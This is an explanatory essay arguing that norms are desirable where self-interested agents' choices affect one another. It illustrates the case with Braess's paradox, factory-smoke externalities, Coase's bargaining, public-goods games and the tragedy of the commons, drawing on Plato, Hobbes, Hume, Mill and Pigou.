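# Why agents who pursue their own interests should be subject to norms

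## The argument and its terms

Norms are rules about what the members of a group must, may or must not do, such as rules about queueing or keeping promises. One of the oldest arguments for norms in moral and social philosophy starts from the premise that agents pursue their own interests and their choices affect one another. Even if no agent is wicked or foolish, their separate choices can leave all of them worse off than a shared rule would. The conclusion is that it is desirable for some norms to constrain or influence what agents choose. Versions of the argument appear in Plato, Hobbes and Hume, and more recently in computer science, where researchers design artificial agents that share an environment.

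### A road at rush hour

Futility Closet's *Braess' Paradox* (2016) sets out a standard example in which 4,000 drivers travel each morning from Start to End. The northern route runs through junction A and the southern route through junction B. The legs from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and the time to cross each, in minutes, is the number of drivers on it divided by 100. The other two legs are wide and take 45 minutes however many drivers use them. The drivers split evenly between the routes, and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

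Planners then open a link between A and B that takes no time to cross. A narrow leg never takes more than 40 minutes, even with every driver on it, while a wide leg always takes 45. Each driver therefore does best to use both narrow legs and the link, whatever the others do. All 4,000 do so, and the trip now takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from a mathematics laboratory at Heidelberg University, shows that no driver can save time by switching alone, because going back to a wide leg would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The new link adds 15 minutes to each driver's trip, or 1,000 hours a morning in total.

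The effect is named after Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) point out in *The Braess Paradox* that it occurs only where road users choose independently. A rule against using the link would bring the trip back to 65 minutes. But drivers would be tempted to break it, because a driver who did so alone would cross two half-empty narrow legs and arrive in about 40 minutes.

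The terms for cases like this come from game theory, which studies how the choices of rational players combine to produce outcomes that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes, none of them may have intended. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg 2012) treats route choice as a game because drivers must judge each route by the congestion on it. A *payoff* is a number for how a player evaluates an outcome, which may be money or, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes, feeling guilty. One option *dominates* another if it gives the player a better payoff whatever the others do, as the link does here. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Here, it is an equilibrium for all 4,000 drivers to take the link. A *Pareto improvement* is a change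 that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, such as the return from 80-minute trips to 65-minute ones.

### Agents, goods and norms

An *agent* is anything that chooses among actions in light of its aims, such as a person, a firm, a state, or perhaps a computer program. An agent is *autonomous* when it makes its own choices and is able to break a norm. In *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, a paper on software agents, López y López, Luck and d’Inverno justify the second condition by arguing that an agent's goals can conflict with a norm, a society's norms can conflict with one another, and an agent can belong to several societies at once. An autonomous agent decides which goal or norm to give up in such cases.

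An agent's *individual good* is what makes things go well for it, and its *interests* are whatever promotes that good. Interests can differ from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of two people who agree to meet at "the cathedral", after which one sets off for St Patrick's and the other for St Brendan's. Their preferences conflict on the way, because each wants to reach a different church, but their interests do not, since both need to meet and lack only information.

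Interests don't have to be selfish either. A parent's life goes worse when a child is ill, so the child's health is among the parent's interests. Suppose that each of the 4,000 drivers is taking a sick child to hospital. None of them is selfish, yet they all arrive 15 minutes later than they could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) makes the general point that members of a group who rationally pursue goals of any kind may all achieve less than if they had not. Impartiality would prevent this. When everyone is on the link, a driver who moves to a wide leg loses 5 minutes but saves each of the other 3,999 a hundredth of a minute, about 40 minutes in total. A driver who counted strangers' minutes equally with their own would move. Few people are that impartial, and a parent with a sick child in the car has good reason not to be.

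The *common good* is what is good for the members of a society taken together. Philosophers dispute whether it is a total computed from individual goods or something more that still changes only when individual goods change. The road example shows why this matters in practice. Average travel time is lowest when 500 drivers may use the link, taking 45 minutes each, and the other 3,500 keep to the old routes, taking 67.5. The average is then about 64.7 minutes, slightly better than 65 for everyone. Whether this is better for the drivers as a group depends on how one judges giving only 500 of them permits for the faster trip.

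Setman and Kelly (2020) describe norms as the social rules, written or unwritten, that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. Expectations separate a norm from a habit. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of others. According to Cristina Bicchieri's 2006 account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people prefer to follow a social norm provided that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. A norm can therefore be in force even where hardly anyone does what it requires. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving Ik hunters went out alone to avoid sharing a kill. Their evasion makes sense only if the norm of sharing still influenced them.

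Norms can affect people's choices in two ways, and many norms use both. *Constraint* removes options or attaches penalties to them, as when a barrier closes a road or drivers are fined for using it. *Influence* leaves the options and material payoffs unchanged and works through expectations, reasons, agreement or conscience, as when drivers promise one another to stay off the road.

### The numbered argument

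With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Agents choose by their own interests.
2. Their choices affect other agents directly.
3. The result of each agent's choice depends on what the others choose.
4. So choices that no norm guides sometimes lead to outcomes that are worse for the common good than other outcomes within the agents' reach.
5. Some norms would improve those outcomes by more than the norms cost.
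6. It is desirable to promote the common good by permissible means.

Therefore it is desirable that such norms, where they are permissible, constrain or influence what agents choose.

Premises 2 and 3 describe different facts. Each driver on a narrow leg directly affects everyone else on it by adding a hundredth of a minute to their trips. The link is an example of interdependence, because it takes a driver to End in 40 minutes or in 80, depending on who else uses it. A factory that poisons a river harms the people downstream whatever they do, so direct harm can arise with very little interdependence.

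Premise 4 includes the word "sometimes" because self-interest does not always produce waste. Before the link opened, the same drivers with the same motives split evenly between two routes and reached the lowest average travel time the network allowed, without needing a norm. Premises 1 to 3 are compatible with both harmony and waste, so we have to examine particular cases to tell which a society has.

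The argument depends heavily on premise 5. A bad outcome alone doesn't justify a norm, because norms have drawbacks too: someone has to teach them, watch for breaches and punish offenders, and people lose options they valued. New York City's congestion charge gives some idea of what a rule can achieve on real roads. Drivers pay $9 for each day they take a car into the central business district at peak hours, according to *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Cook, Kreidieh, Vasserman and colleagues found in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* that the toll raised speeds inside the zone by 11%, with little effect on consumer spending or foot traffic. Many trips outside the zone also became faster, though their drivers paid nothing. This is good evidence that a rule can relieve congestion, but weaker evidence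 that the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, because the gain in speed doesn't account for the money drivers pay or the trips some of them give up. It also isn't evidence of a Pareto improvement unless the city compensates those who lose.

Premise 6 is the only moral premise, and it needs the qualification "permissible" to exclude rules that save time but are wrong. For example, barring 1,000 of the 4,000 drivers from the road would cut the trip to 60 minutes for the remaining 3,000, even with all of them on the link. But choosing those 1,000 by their religion would be wrong however much time it saved.

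### Desirability, explanation and reasons to obey

The conclusion is that certain norms would be good to have. It does not follow that their usefulness explains why they exist, or that each agent has reason to obey them.

A norm's usefulness is at most part of the explanation for its existence, which must also show how people came to expect the behaviour of one another. The view that norms exist because they are useful has had serious defenders. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 1977 that situations in which self-centred choices leave everyone worse off generate the norms that solve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms collects the objections. Jon Elster pointed out that even where a norm serves some goal, that goal is usually not why it emerged. Many norms serve no good goal, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities. Bicchieri observes that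 corruption can survive even when it brings a society close to collapse. A useful norm may also fail to appear, so the 4,000 drivers could lose their 15 minutes every morning for decades.

A norm can benefit everyone without giving each person a reason to obey it on every occasion, though the two are easily confused because each person asked to obey also benefits from the norm. The driver on the road gains from other drivers' compliance. If the others comply, breaking the rule means arriving in 40 minutes instead of 65. A driver can therefore sincerely support the rule and still wonder why they should keep it this morning, as Hobbes's Foole and Hume's sensible knave would. Conversely, where neighbours punish anyone who breaks a harmful norm, each person may have a strong reason to obey it even though all of them would be better off without it.

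### From Glaucon's challenge to artificial agents

These claims have sometimes been separated in the argument's history. In Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Glaucon presents a theory of justice that he does not believe because he wants to hear Socrates refute it. According to this theory, doing wrong is naturally good and suffering wrong is naturally bad, but the bad outweighs the good. People who have experienced both, and who cannot do wrong without also suffering it, agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. Justice, on this account, is a compromise between the best life, doing wrong with impunity, and the worst, suffering wrong without redress.

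So far this explains why the norm arose and what people gain from it. Glaucon then tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon suggests that a just man with such a ring would do the same. The compact gives people who are vulnerable a reason to be just, and the ring removes that vulnerability. Plato wants to know what reason the individual has to be just, and he has Socrates answer that justice is itself part of a person's own good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding observes, Plato is not concerned with how unjust conduct threatens the goods that people produce together.

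Hobbes describes the threat to joint goods in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines people with no common power over them, so nearly equal that the weakest can kill the strongest. Whoever plants or builds must expect others to come and take the proceeds. Striking first is then the most reasonable form of defence, even for people who would be content with modest holdings, because some of their neighbours may not be. Nobody farms, trades or builds in such a condition, since nobody can count on keeping what they produce. Hobbes's solution is for each person to be willing to give up the right to everything, but only "when others are so too", because anyone who disarmed alone would be open to attack. His account of what reason requires of each person thus includes interdependence (premise 3 above), which is why he thinks peace needs a power that can make everyone's compliance credible.

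In *Of the origin of government*, a section of the *Treatise* of 1739–40, Hume adds that cooperation is harder in large groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the whole project will lapse if he fails to do his part. A thousand people cannot do this, because they struggle to agree on so complicated a plan and even more to carry it out, as each looks for an excuse to leave the labour to the rest.

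Suppose each owner of a meadow values having it drained at 20 and avoiding their share of the work at 10. If there are two owners and one shirks, the meadow stays wet, so the shirker gains 10 but loses 20. If there are a thousand owners and one shirks, only a thousandth of the meadow stays wet, so the shirker gains 10 and loses 0.02. If all thousand shirk for this reason, each misses out on a net gain of 10.

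Hume also thought that people fail to follow even the interests they recognise, because a small advantage today moves them more than a large one later. Seeing others break the rules gives them a further reason to do the same, since anyone who keeps the rules alone is exploited for it. His remedy is government, in which a few magistrates have an immediate interest in enforcing justice and make everyone else comply. He grants that magistrates have the same weaknesses as other people, so the remedy works only to the extent that their position leaves them little to gain from injustice, which is a lot to assume.

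In *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, Jan Odelstad and Magnus Boman (2003) restate the problem for machines, asking how individual autonomy can be reconciled with collective rationality, the rationality of the group. In their design, each agent ranks the states that its possible actions would bring about. Norms rule out some of those actions, and the agent takes the remaining action whose result it ranks highest. They illustrate this with a team of robots gathering nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot tries to collect as much as it can, subject to norms about how closely one robot may approach another.

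These robots cannot break a norm, so they lack part of autonomy as defined above. Two of the old questions also matter less, because the norms exist only because a designer put them there, and no robot needs a reason to obey. The question of whether the norms are good remains, and Odelstad and Boman suggest running the system under different sets of norms and scoring the results, possibly for fairness as well as efficiency. In López y López and colleagues' model, by contrast, an agent chooses whether to join a society, and does so if the goals that membership serves are at least as important to it as the goals that its duties would hinder. It adopts the society's norms when it joins, but may still decide not to comply when a norm applies.

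## Direct effects on others: harm and external costs

Premise 2 of the argument is that agents' choices directly affect other agents. Hardly anyone denies this, but almost everything a person does affects somebody, so the premise is too broad to justify a norm by itself. The argument also needs an account of which effects matter. The philosopher John Stuart Mill asked which effects make a person answerable to others, and the economist Arthur Pigou asked which effects lead to waste.

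Suppose a factory stands next to a laundry. The factory saves 60 a year by not fitting a filter to its chimney, and its smoke costs the laundry 150 a year in spoiled washing.

### What Mill counts as harm

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defended what is now called the harm principle, which says that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. By power he meant both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion, so the principle covers social norms as well as laws. He thought a person's own good was a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to compel or punish them. He did not extend the principle to children or, notoriously, to whole societies he considered backward.

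Mill understands harm as damage to interests. In his view, some interests ought to count as rights, by law or by tacit understanding, and the law may punish anyone who violates them. Public opinion, but not the law, may punish people who hurt others or show them too little consideration without violating a right. Failing to act can also be a harm, as when someone refuses to testify in court, to bear a fair share of the common defence, or to save a life when this is plainly their duty. But Mill calls for much more caution in forcing people to prevent evils than in stopping them from causing evils.

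Mill also considered the objection that nobody lives in isolation. A man who ruins his health or wastes his money hurts his family, deprives the community of his services and sets a bad example. If all of this counts as harm, the principle protects nothing. Mill replied that society may step in when conduct breaches a definite duty to someone, or causes definite damage or the definite risk of it. It may punish a spendthrift who cannot pay his creditors, but for failing the creditors and not for the extravagance. He would be just as culpable if he had put their money into the most prudent investment. Society should not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but it should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty. Mill thought society could tolerate vaguer and more remote injuries for the sake of freedom.

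The factory's smoke easily meets this test, since it does definite damage to a particular business that never agreed to it. In Mill's view, once conduct damages other people's interests, society has jurisdiction over it and can discuss whether interfering would promote the general welfare. Premise 2 therefore establishes only that a norm against the smoke is open to discussion, not that anyone should forbid it. Premise 5 addresses whether the norm would do more good than harm, and the economists have more to offer than Mill on that question.

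### Uncompensated costs

Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society. The two differ when someone serving a paying customer also helps or hurts third parties, and nobody can charge those who gain or make the agent compensate those who lose. A lamp at a private door lights the street for passers-by, and a lighthouse guides ships that pay no toll. But one landowner's game preserve sends rabbits over a neighbour's fields, and factory smoke makes townspeople spend more on washing, cleaning and artificial light. Economists now call such an effect an *externality*, a cost or benefit to others that the agent neither pays for nor is paid for.

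Harm and externality overlap, but harm is a moral idea and externality an economic one. Harming someone, in the sense that matters to Mill, means wronging them. An externality is an uncompensated effect on others, good or bad. Someone whose doorstep lamp also lights the street wrongs nobody, though there will be too few lamps if owners consider only their own doorsteps. A burglar who later fully compensates the owner for the loss and distress leaves no externality, but he has still wronged the owner, because removing a wrong usually takes consent.

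In the example, the factory saves 60 and the laundry loses 150, so together they are 90 worse off than they would be with a filter. Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm others and subsidizing those that benefit them. If the factory must pay a tax of 150 for every year it emits smoke, it will fit the filter, since 60 is less than 150. It will do the same if it is liable to the laundry for the damage, or if the law prohibits smoke.

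The three rules have different results if the filter costs 200.

| Rule | Filter costs 60 | Filter costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Smoke; the laundry loses 150 | Smoke; the laundry loses 150 |
| Tax of 150 | Filter; the factory spends 60 | Smoke; the factory pays the treasury 150 and the laundry loses 150 |
| Liability | Filter; the factory spends 60 | Smoke; the factory pays the laundry 150 |
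| Prohibition | Filter; the factory spends 60 | Filter; the factory spends 200 |

With the more expensive filter, the prohibition forces the factory to spend 200 to prevent damage of 150, which leaves the two businesses together 50 worse off than with no rule. The tax and the liability rule avoid this waste because they charge the factory an amount equal to the damage, and the factory, which knows what a filter costs, installs one only if it costs less than the charge. A legislator who wants to prohibit smoke only where the damage exceeds the cost of a filter has to know both amounts. A prohibition may still be the better rule where the damage is hard to measure, or where it consists of deaths that money cannot compensate for.

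The tax and the liability rule both lead to the efficient choice, but they differ in a morally important way. With the more expensive filter, the laundry is compensated only under the liability rule. Under the tax, it still loses 150 a year through no fault of its own. A norm can therefore remove the waste Pigou was concerned about and still leave the harm that concerned Mill unrepaired.

### Coase's objection

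In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that economists asked the wrong question when they asked how to restrain a factory that harmed its neighbours. He saw the harm as reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours would harm the factory. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Stopping the machines would give the town more doctoring and fewer sweets, so Coase thought the question was which of the two was worth more.

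The party who causes the smoke may therefore not be the one who should act. Suppose the laundry could avoid all the damage by drying its washing indoors for 40 a year. That would be the cheapest solution, but a tax of 150 on smoke would still lead the factory to spend 60 on a filter, 20 more than necessary. In Coase's own version, the damage is $100, the filter costs $90 and the victims could avoid the harm for $40, so the tax wastes $50. A tax on smoke also gives newcomers no reason to consider that settling near the factory increases the damage and hence the tax.

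Coase's best-known point is that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the efficient result whatever the law is, and the law will affect only who pays whom. Suppose that the filter costs 60, as before, but that indoor drying is impossible and the factory has a right to smoke. The laundry will pay up to 150 for clean air, and the factory will accept anything over 60. If they settle on 100, the factory fits the filter and gains 40, while the laundry gains 50. If the filter costs 200, the laundry will not offer enough to cover it, so the smoke continues, which is the efficient result. Now suppose that the laundry has a right to clean air. The factory will fit the filter if it costs 60, but if it costs 200, the factory will instead pay the laundry between 150 and 200 for permission to smoke.

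Coase showed why this holds in general with the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer adds $3 to the damage. If the rancher is liable, he pays $3 in compensation for keeping the third steer. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. Either way the steer costs him $3, so he will keep it only if it is worth more than that to him.

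Nobody would need a norm against smoke if bargaining were costless, but Coase called that assumption very unrealistic. He pointed out that people have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. The factory and the laundry have 90 to gain from a deal, so they will not make one if these steps cost more than 90. They may also fail to agree because each holds out for a larger share. According to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, economists took to the opening sections of Coase's article, on costless bargaining, and showed less interest in the rest, which dealt with a world where bargaining is costly.

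Bargaining is much harder when the smoke harms many people. If it harmed 150 households instead of the laundry, and each lost 1 a year, they could buy the filter for 0.40 each, but every household would rather leave the others to pay. Giving the households a right to clean air doesn't solve the problem when preventing the smoke would cost the factory more than the smoke costs them. If the filter cost 200, the factory would gain by paying each household 1.20 for its consent, a total of 180. But if the factory needs every household's consent, any one of them can hold out for 20. For smoke that affects a vast number of people, Coase himself discussed direct regulation as an alternative to the market.

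Bargaining also depends on norms. Coase noted that the parties must first know who has which rights, since otherwise they have nothing to trade. They also need a norm of keeping agreements, or the factory could take the laundry's 100 and keep emitting smoke. And they need some limit on threats, because if people can demand payment for stopping any nuisance, starting nuisances becomes profitable. Coase allowed that a rancher might enlarge his herd just to get a bigger payment, but he treated this as a preliminary to the bargain that would not change its final result. The result stays the same only if bargaining costs nothing. The objection therefore shows that not every external cost calls for its own norm, but it relies on norms of property and contract.

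Coase's view of harm as reciprocal also raises a moral difficulty. Theft is reciprocal in his sense, since protecting the owner of a purse frustrates the thief. Mill thought there was no parity between the thief's desire to take the purse and the owner's desire to keep it, and few people would decide who should have it by asking which of them values it more. The fact that each party imposes a cost on the other does not show that each wrongs the other. Coase limited his analysis to the market value of production, and he accepted that a final choice between social arrangements must consider their effects on all spheres of life.

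### The invisible hand

A more sweeping objection is that self-interest needs little guidance because markets already direct it toward the common good. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that an invisible hand often leads a merchant who seeks only his own gain to promote an end he did not intend. The merchant directs his capital to where it produces the most value because that is also where it earns him the most.

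The modern version is the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in general form in 1951. Under certain conditions, no Pareto improvement is possible when a market is in equilibrium, that is, when everyone has made the best trades they can at the going prices.

The proof starts by supposing that some other distribution of goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ann's new goods must cost more than her income, since otherwise she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their incomes, since otherwise they could have afforded something they liked better. So the new goods cost more in total than everyone's combined income. But total income equals the value of everything the economy produces or already has, and profit-seeking firms have made that value as large as it can be at those prices,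 so the new distribution would require more goods than the economy can provide.

Each condition of the theorem supports a step in this proof, and each can fail:

- *No externalities.* The proof assumes that people choose everything that affects how well off they are, subject only to their incomes. The laundry can choose its soap and its staff but not the air, so it loses 150 even if it makes every purchase perfectly.
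- *No market power.* Buyers and sellers must take prices as given. Suppose the only laundry in town charges 10 for a load that costs it 4 to wash. A customer who would pay 7 goes without, though both would gain from a sale at 6. The laundry refuses because a lower price for everyone would cost it more on its existing customers.
- *Complete markets.* Everything people care about must have a price, including future deliveries and insurance against every risk. Two farmers in different valleys might both gain from a promise that whoever has rain will help the other, but if nobody offers such contracts they will both bear the full risk.

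Pigou thought the first condition failed badly in the layout of towns. He compared a town built by separate speculators to a picture in which a different artist paints each square inch, and concluded that no invisible hand could be relied on to arrange the whole town well.

Premise 4 is only that unguided choices *sometimes* lead to worse outcomes than others that were possible. The theorem is compatible with this and even helps us find such outcomes. It also doesn't describe choices made without norms, because people who trade already follow norms against theft and fraud. And the absence of a Pareto improvement is a low standard. If one person owned nearly everything and wanted to keep it, no change could help the others without making the owner worse off. Anyone who thinks the common good depends on how goods are shared can accept the theorem and still think this outcome is bad.

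The objection is stronger against particular norms, such as those that fix prices in a market with many sellers. Mill agreed with it here. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* he described trade as a social act that society is entitled to regulate, but he thought goods would be cheaper and better if producers and buyers were left free. Even where a condition of the theorem fails, a norm may make matters worse. Coase complained that economists compared the market with an ideal world nobody knew how to reach, instead of with real alternatives and what those would cost to run.

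### From external costs to norms

External costs can be a reason for having a norm, and the sociologist James Coleman thought that they also help to explain why norms arise. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), he treated a norm as a group's right to control certain actions of individuals. As Opp (2018) explains in *Externalities, Social Networks and the Emergence of Norms*, Coleman held that people come to want this right when an action has similar external effects on many of them, they cannot easily set up a market in the right to control it, and none of them would profit from buying control on their own.

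A single laundry that loses 150 to the factory's smoke can pay the factory 60 or a little more for a filter, so it doesn't need a norm. When 150 households lose 1 each, none of them will spend 60 to save 1, so a rule against smoke would help them as a group. But somebody has to rebuke or punish offenders, which takes effort and benefits everyone else too, so each household would rather leave it to others. Coleman thought that close relationships among the victims help to solve this problem, because people who know one another can act together against an offender.

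Opp raised several difficulties for this account. People tolerate minor externalities, such as a ringing phone on a train, and some norms even require tolerance, as with crying children. Close friends may also discourage one another from confronting an offender when doing so is dangerous or hopeless. And some norms, such as table manners and fashions, seem to arise without any external cost. Opp (2026) therefore revised the theory in *How to integrate theories of norm emergence*, adding a second source of norms. A group may adopt norms to distinguish itself from outsiders and to show its members' commitment, as the Hells Angels motorcycle club does. He also gave more weight to the costs of reaching agreement and to broader norms that people already hold.

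Because groups also adopt norms to set themselves apart, the existence of a norm is much weaker evidence that it prevents an external cost than it would be if every norm came from such a cost. A defender of the norm therefore has to show what cost it prevents.

Opp drew the new elements partly from the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who had tested Coase's cattle example on real ranchers. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) studied Shasta County in northern California, mostly through interviews in 1982. Most of the county is "open range", where a rancher is generally not liable when cattle stray onto a neighbour's unfenced land. But since 1945 the county's elected board has been able to "close" the range in particular areas, which makes ranchers there liable for the damage whether or not they were careless. The board had done this dozens of times, each time changing the rule that Coase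 had varied in his example.

Ellickson found that the change made no difference to things like the quality of the fences between ranches and farms. Coase's story predicts this result, but on the assumption that bargaining is easy and neighbours trade their way around the law. Neighbours in Shasta County actually ignored legal rules because they were hard to learn and enforce, and followed informal norms instead. Stray cattle were a minor irritation between people who would go on dealing with one another for years. Neighbours let small damage pass, kept a rough mental account of who owed whom, and dealt with persistent offenders themselves. *Norms in Law and Economics* (McAdams and Rasmusen, 2005) cites Ellickson's later book as a source on the use of gossip and the destruction of property as informal punishments.

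The law did have some effect. *Your Book Review: Order Without Law*, a review of that book, reports that some traditional ranchers, who couldn't afford fences, gave up their grazing leases in an area once the range was closed. *Beastly Neighbors*, another review, notes that Ellickson sometimes conceded that law affects informal order. The historian Peter Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, objected that both Coase and Ellickson relied on a flawed picture of people as rational economic actors. Even so, Shasta County is good evidence that norms can control external costs where people neither bargain over their rights nor sue. It is much weaker evidence that norms can control factory smoke over a city, where the victims don't know the factory's owner and have no continuing relationship to protect.

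### Lost customers, offence and risk

Suppose that no smoke reaches the laundry, but a rival opens across the street and costs it 150 a year, as much as the smoke did. Mill thought this loss gave the laundry no claim, because people are generally better off if competitors may pursue their aims without worrying about one another's disappointment. He thought society should interfere only if the rival used force, fraud or treachery. Pigou reached a similar conclusion by adding up the gains and losses. If the laundry washes 100 loads and competition cuts the price of each from 5 to 3.50, the laundry loses 150 and its customers gain 150. The smoke saves the factory only 60. But the laundry's owner is still 150 poorer under competition, so a community may have reason to help people whom competition ruins, even though it has no reason to stop the competition.

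The moral and economic ideas differ more sharply over offence. Suppose 200 people would each pay 1 to stop a neighbour from eating pork at home, and the neighbour would pay 150 to continue. If every unwelcome effect counts as an external cost, a ban produces a net gain of 50. Mill would not count this distaste, because what someone eats is their own concern, even where a majority finds it revolting. Yet he allowed society to prohibit some acts in public, such as offences against decency, that it must leave alone in private. This distinction is defensible if it rests on whether others can avoid the act. People in the street cannot help seeing what happens there, while someone upset by a private meal suffers only from knowing about it.

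Finally, suppose the factory stores a solvent that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of exploding and doing 15,000 of damage to its neighbours. A safer tank would remove the danger for 60 a year. In most years nobody loses anything, but on average the risk costs the neighbours 15,000/100 = 150 a year, the same as the smoke. Mill placed "a definite risk of damage" within society's jurisdiction. Making the factory pay after an explosion may not be enough. If it has only 5,000 to lose before it goes bankrupt, the risk costs it 5,000/100 = 50 a year, which is less than the price of the tank. Requiring the tank in advance works better. Mill nonetheless warned that governments abuse the power to prevent harm more easily than the power to punish it, since almost any freedom makes some crime easier. Because poisons also have innocent uses, he proposed that sellers label the bottle and record the buyer's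 name and purpose, which would make a poisoner easier to catch without keeping the poison from anyone else.

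## Strategic interdependence: when separate choices leave everyone worse off

The harm from the factory's smoke goes only from the factory to the laundry. Premise 3 is about cases like the rush-hour road, where each agent's outcome depends on what all of them choose. These cases give premise 4 its clearest support.

### A contribution game

Suppose four people have 20 each. Each can keep the money or put any part of it into a common pool, and every unit in the pool pays 0.4 to each of the four, including those who gave nothing. They choose at the same time. Someone who gives *g* ends up with

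20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the total that all four give).

If everyone gives everything, the pool holds 80 and each person gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If one person gives nothing while the others give everything, that free rider gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44. If one person gives everything while the others give nothing, that giver gets 0.4 × 20 = 8.

| Others who give everything | Payoff from giving everything | Payoff from giving nothing |
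|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Giving nothing pays 12 more in every row because each unit given costs the giver 1 and brings back only 0.4, whatever the others do. Giving nothing therefore dominates. But each unit given brings the group 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the four end up with 20 each when they could have had 32.

This is a *prisoner's dilemma* with four players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked out the two-player structure in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story that gave it its name. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) uses a version in which the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each gets 2 years in prison, and if both confess, each gets 10. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 12. Confessing saves each suspect two years whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves eight years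 more than if both had stayed silent.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 112 students played the four-person game for ten rounds. In groups whose members changed every round, players gave an average of 3.7 of their 20. By the last round the average was 1.9, and 75% of players gave nothing. In groups that stayed together, players gave an average of 7.5, which fell to 3.2 in the last round, when 53% gave nothing. An average gift of 7.5 leaves players with 24.5 on average, whereas each would have 32 if everyone gave all 20.

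These players were not simply selfish, since selfish players would have given nothing from the start. Fehr and Gächter suggest that many people are willing to give as long as others do, but hate giving while others free ride. In this version of the game, players could respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurt everyone who was still giving. Contributions rose sharply when players could pay to penalise one another.

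Farmers who share irrigation channels face the same incentives outside the laboratory. In an example from CORE Econ's *Public good games and cooperation*, a contribution costs a farmer $10 and adds $8 to the crop on each of four farms. A farmer loses $2 by contributing, but each would gain $22 if all four contributed. Yet many villages in India and Nepal do maintain their channels, and CORE Econ reports that those with less inequality maintain them better. Many of these villages have rules about who must do what, so their success doesn't count against premise 4, which concerns choices that no norm guides.

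### Overuse of a commons

People can also ruin a shared resource by taking too much from it. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made this problem famous with the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. The extra overgrazing does harm of −1, but all the herdsmen share that harm, so he bears only a fraction of it. He therefore adds another animal, and so does everyone else, until they ruin the pasture.

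Suppose five herders share a pasture, and each animal is worth 120 minus the total number of animals, because crowding leaves less grass for each. A herder who owns *h* of the *N* animals gets *h* × (120 − *N*). Adding one more animal brings her about 120 − *N* but lowers the value of each of her *h* existing animals by 1. She keeps adding animals until the gain equals the loss, at *h* = 120 − *N*. If all five do the same, then *N* = 5*h*, so *h* = 120 − 5*h* and *h* = 20. The pasture then holds 100 animals worth 20 each, and every herder gets 20 × 20 = 400.

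The herders could do much better. Together they earn *N* × (120 − *N*), which is highest at *N* = 60. If each keeps 12 animals, every animal is worth 60 and every herder earns 12 × 60 = 720.

But this plan is not an equilibrium. If the other four keep 12 each, or 48 in total, the fifth herder gets *h* × (72 − *h*), which is highest at 36 animals. She then earns 36 × 36 = 1,296, a gain of 576, while each of the others drops from 720 to 12 × 36 = 432. Even adding just a thirteenth animal earns her 13 × 59 − 720 = 47 more, but the other four lose 48 between them, more than she gains.

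A herder's best herd size depends on what the others do. It is 36 animals if the others keep 12 each, and 20 if they keep 20 each. If the only choices were 12 and 20, however, 20 would always give a higher payoff, by 320 if the others all kept 12 and by 64 if they all kept 20. The choice between 12 and 20 is therefore a prisoner's dilemma.

The outcome here falls short of the ruin that Hardin predicted. The herders stop at 100 animals and earn 2,000 in total, 44% less than the 3,600 they could have earned. The loss grows with the number of herders, because each owns a smaller share of the animals and so bears less of the damage from overcrowding. American University's *Managing a Commons* works through the case of two herders, who together keep a third more animals than they should. With the numbers above, they keep 80 animals instead of 60 and lose only 11% of the possible earnings. With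 119 herders, each keeps one animal, the animals are worth 1 each, and the herders lose 97%.

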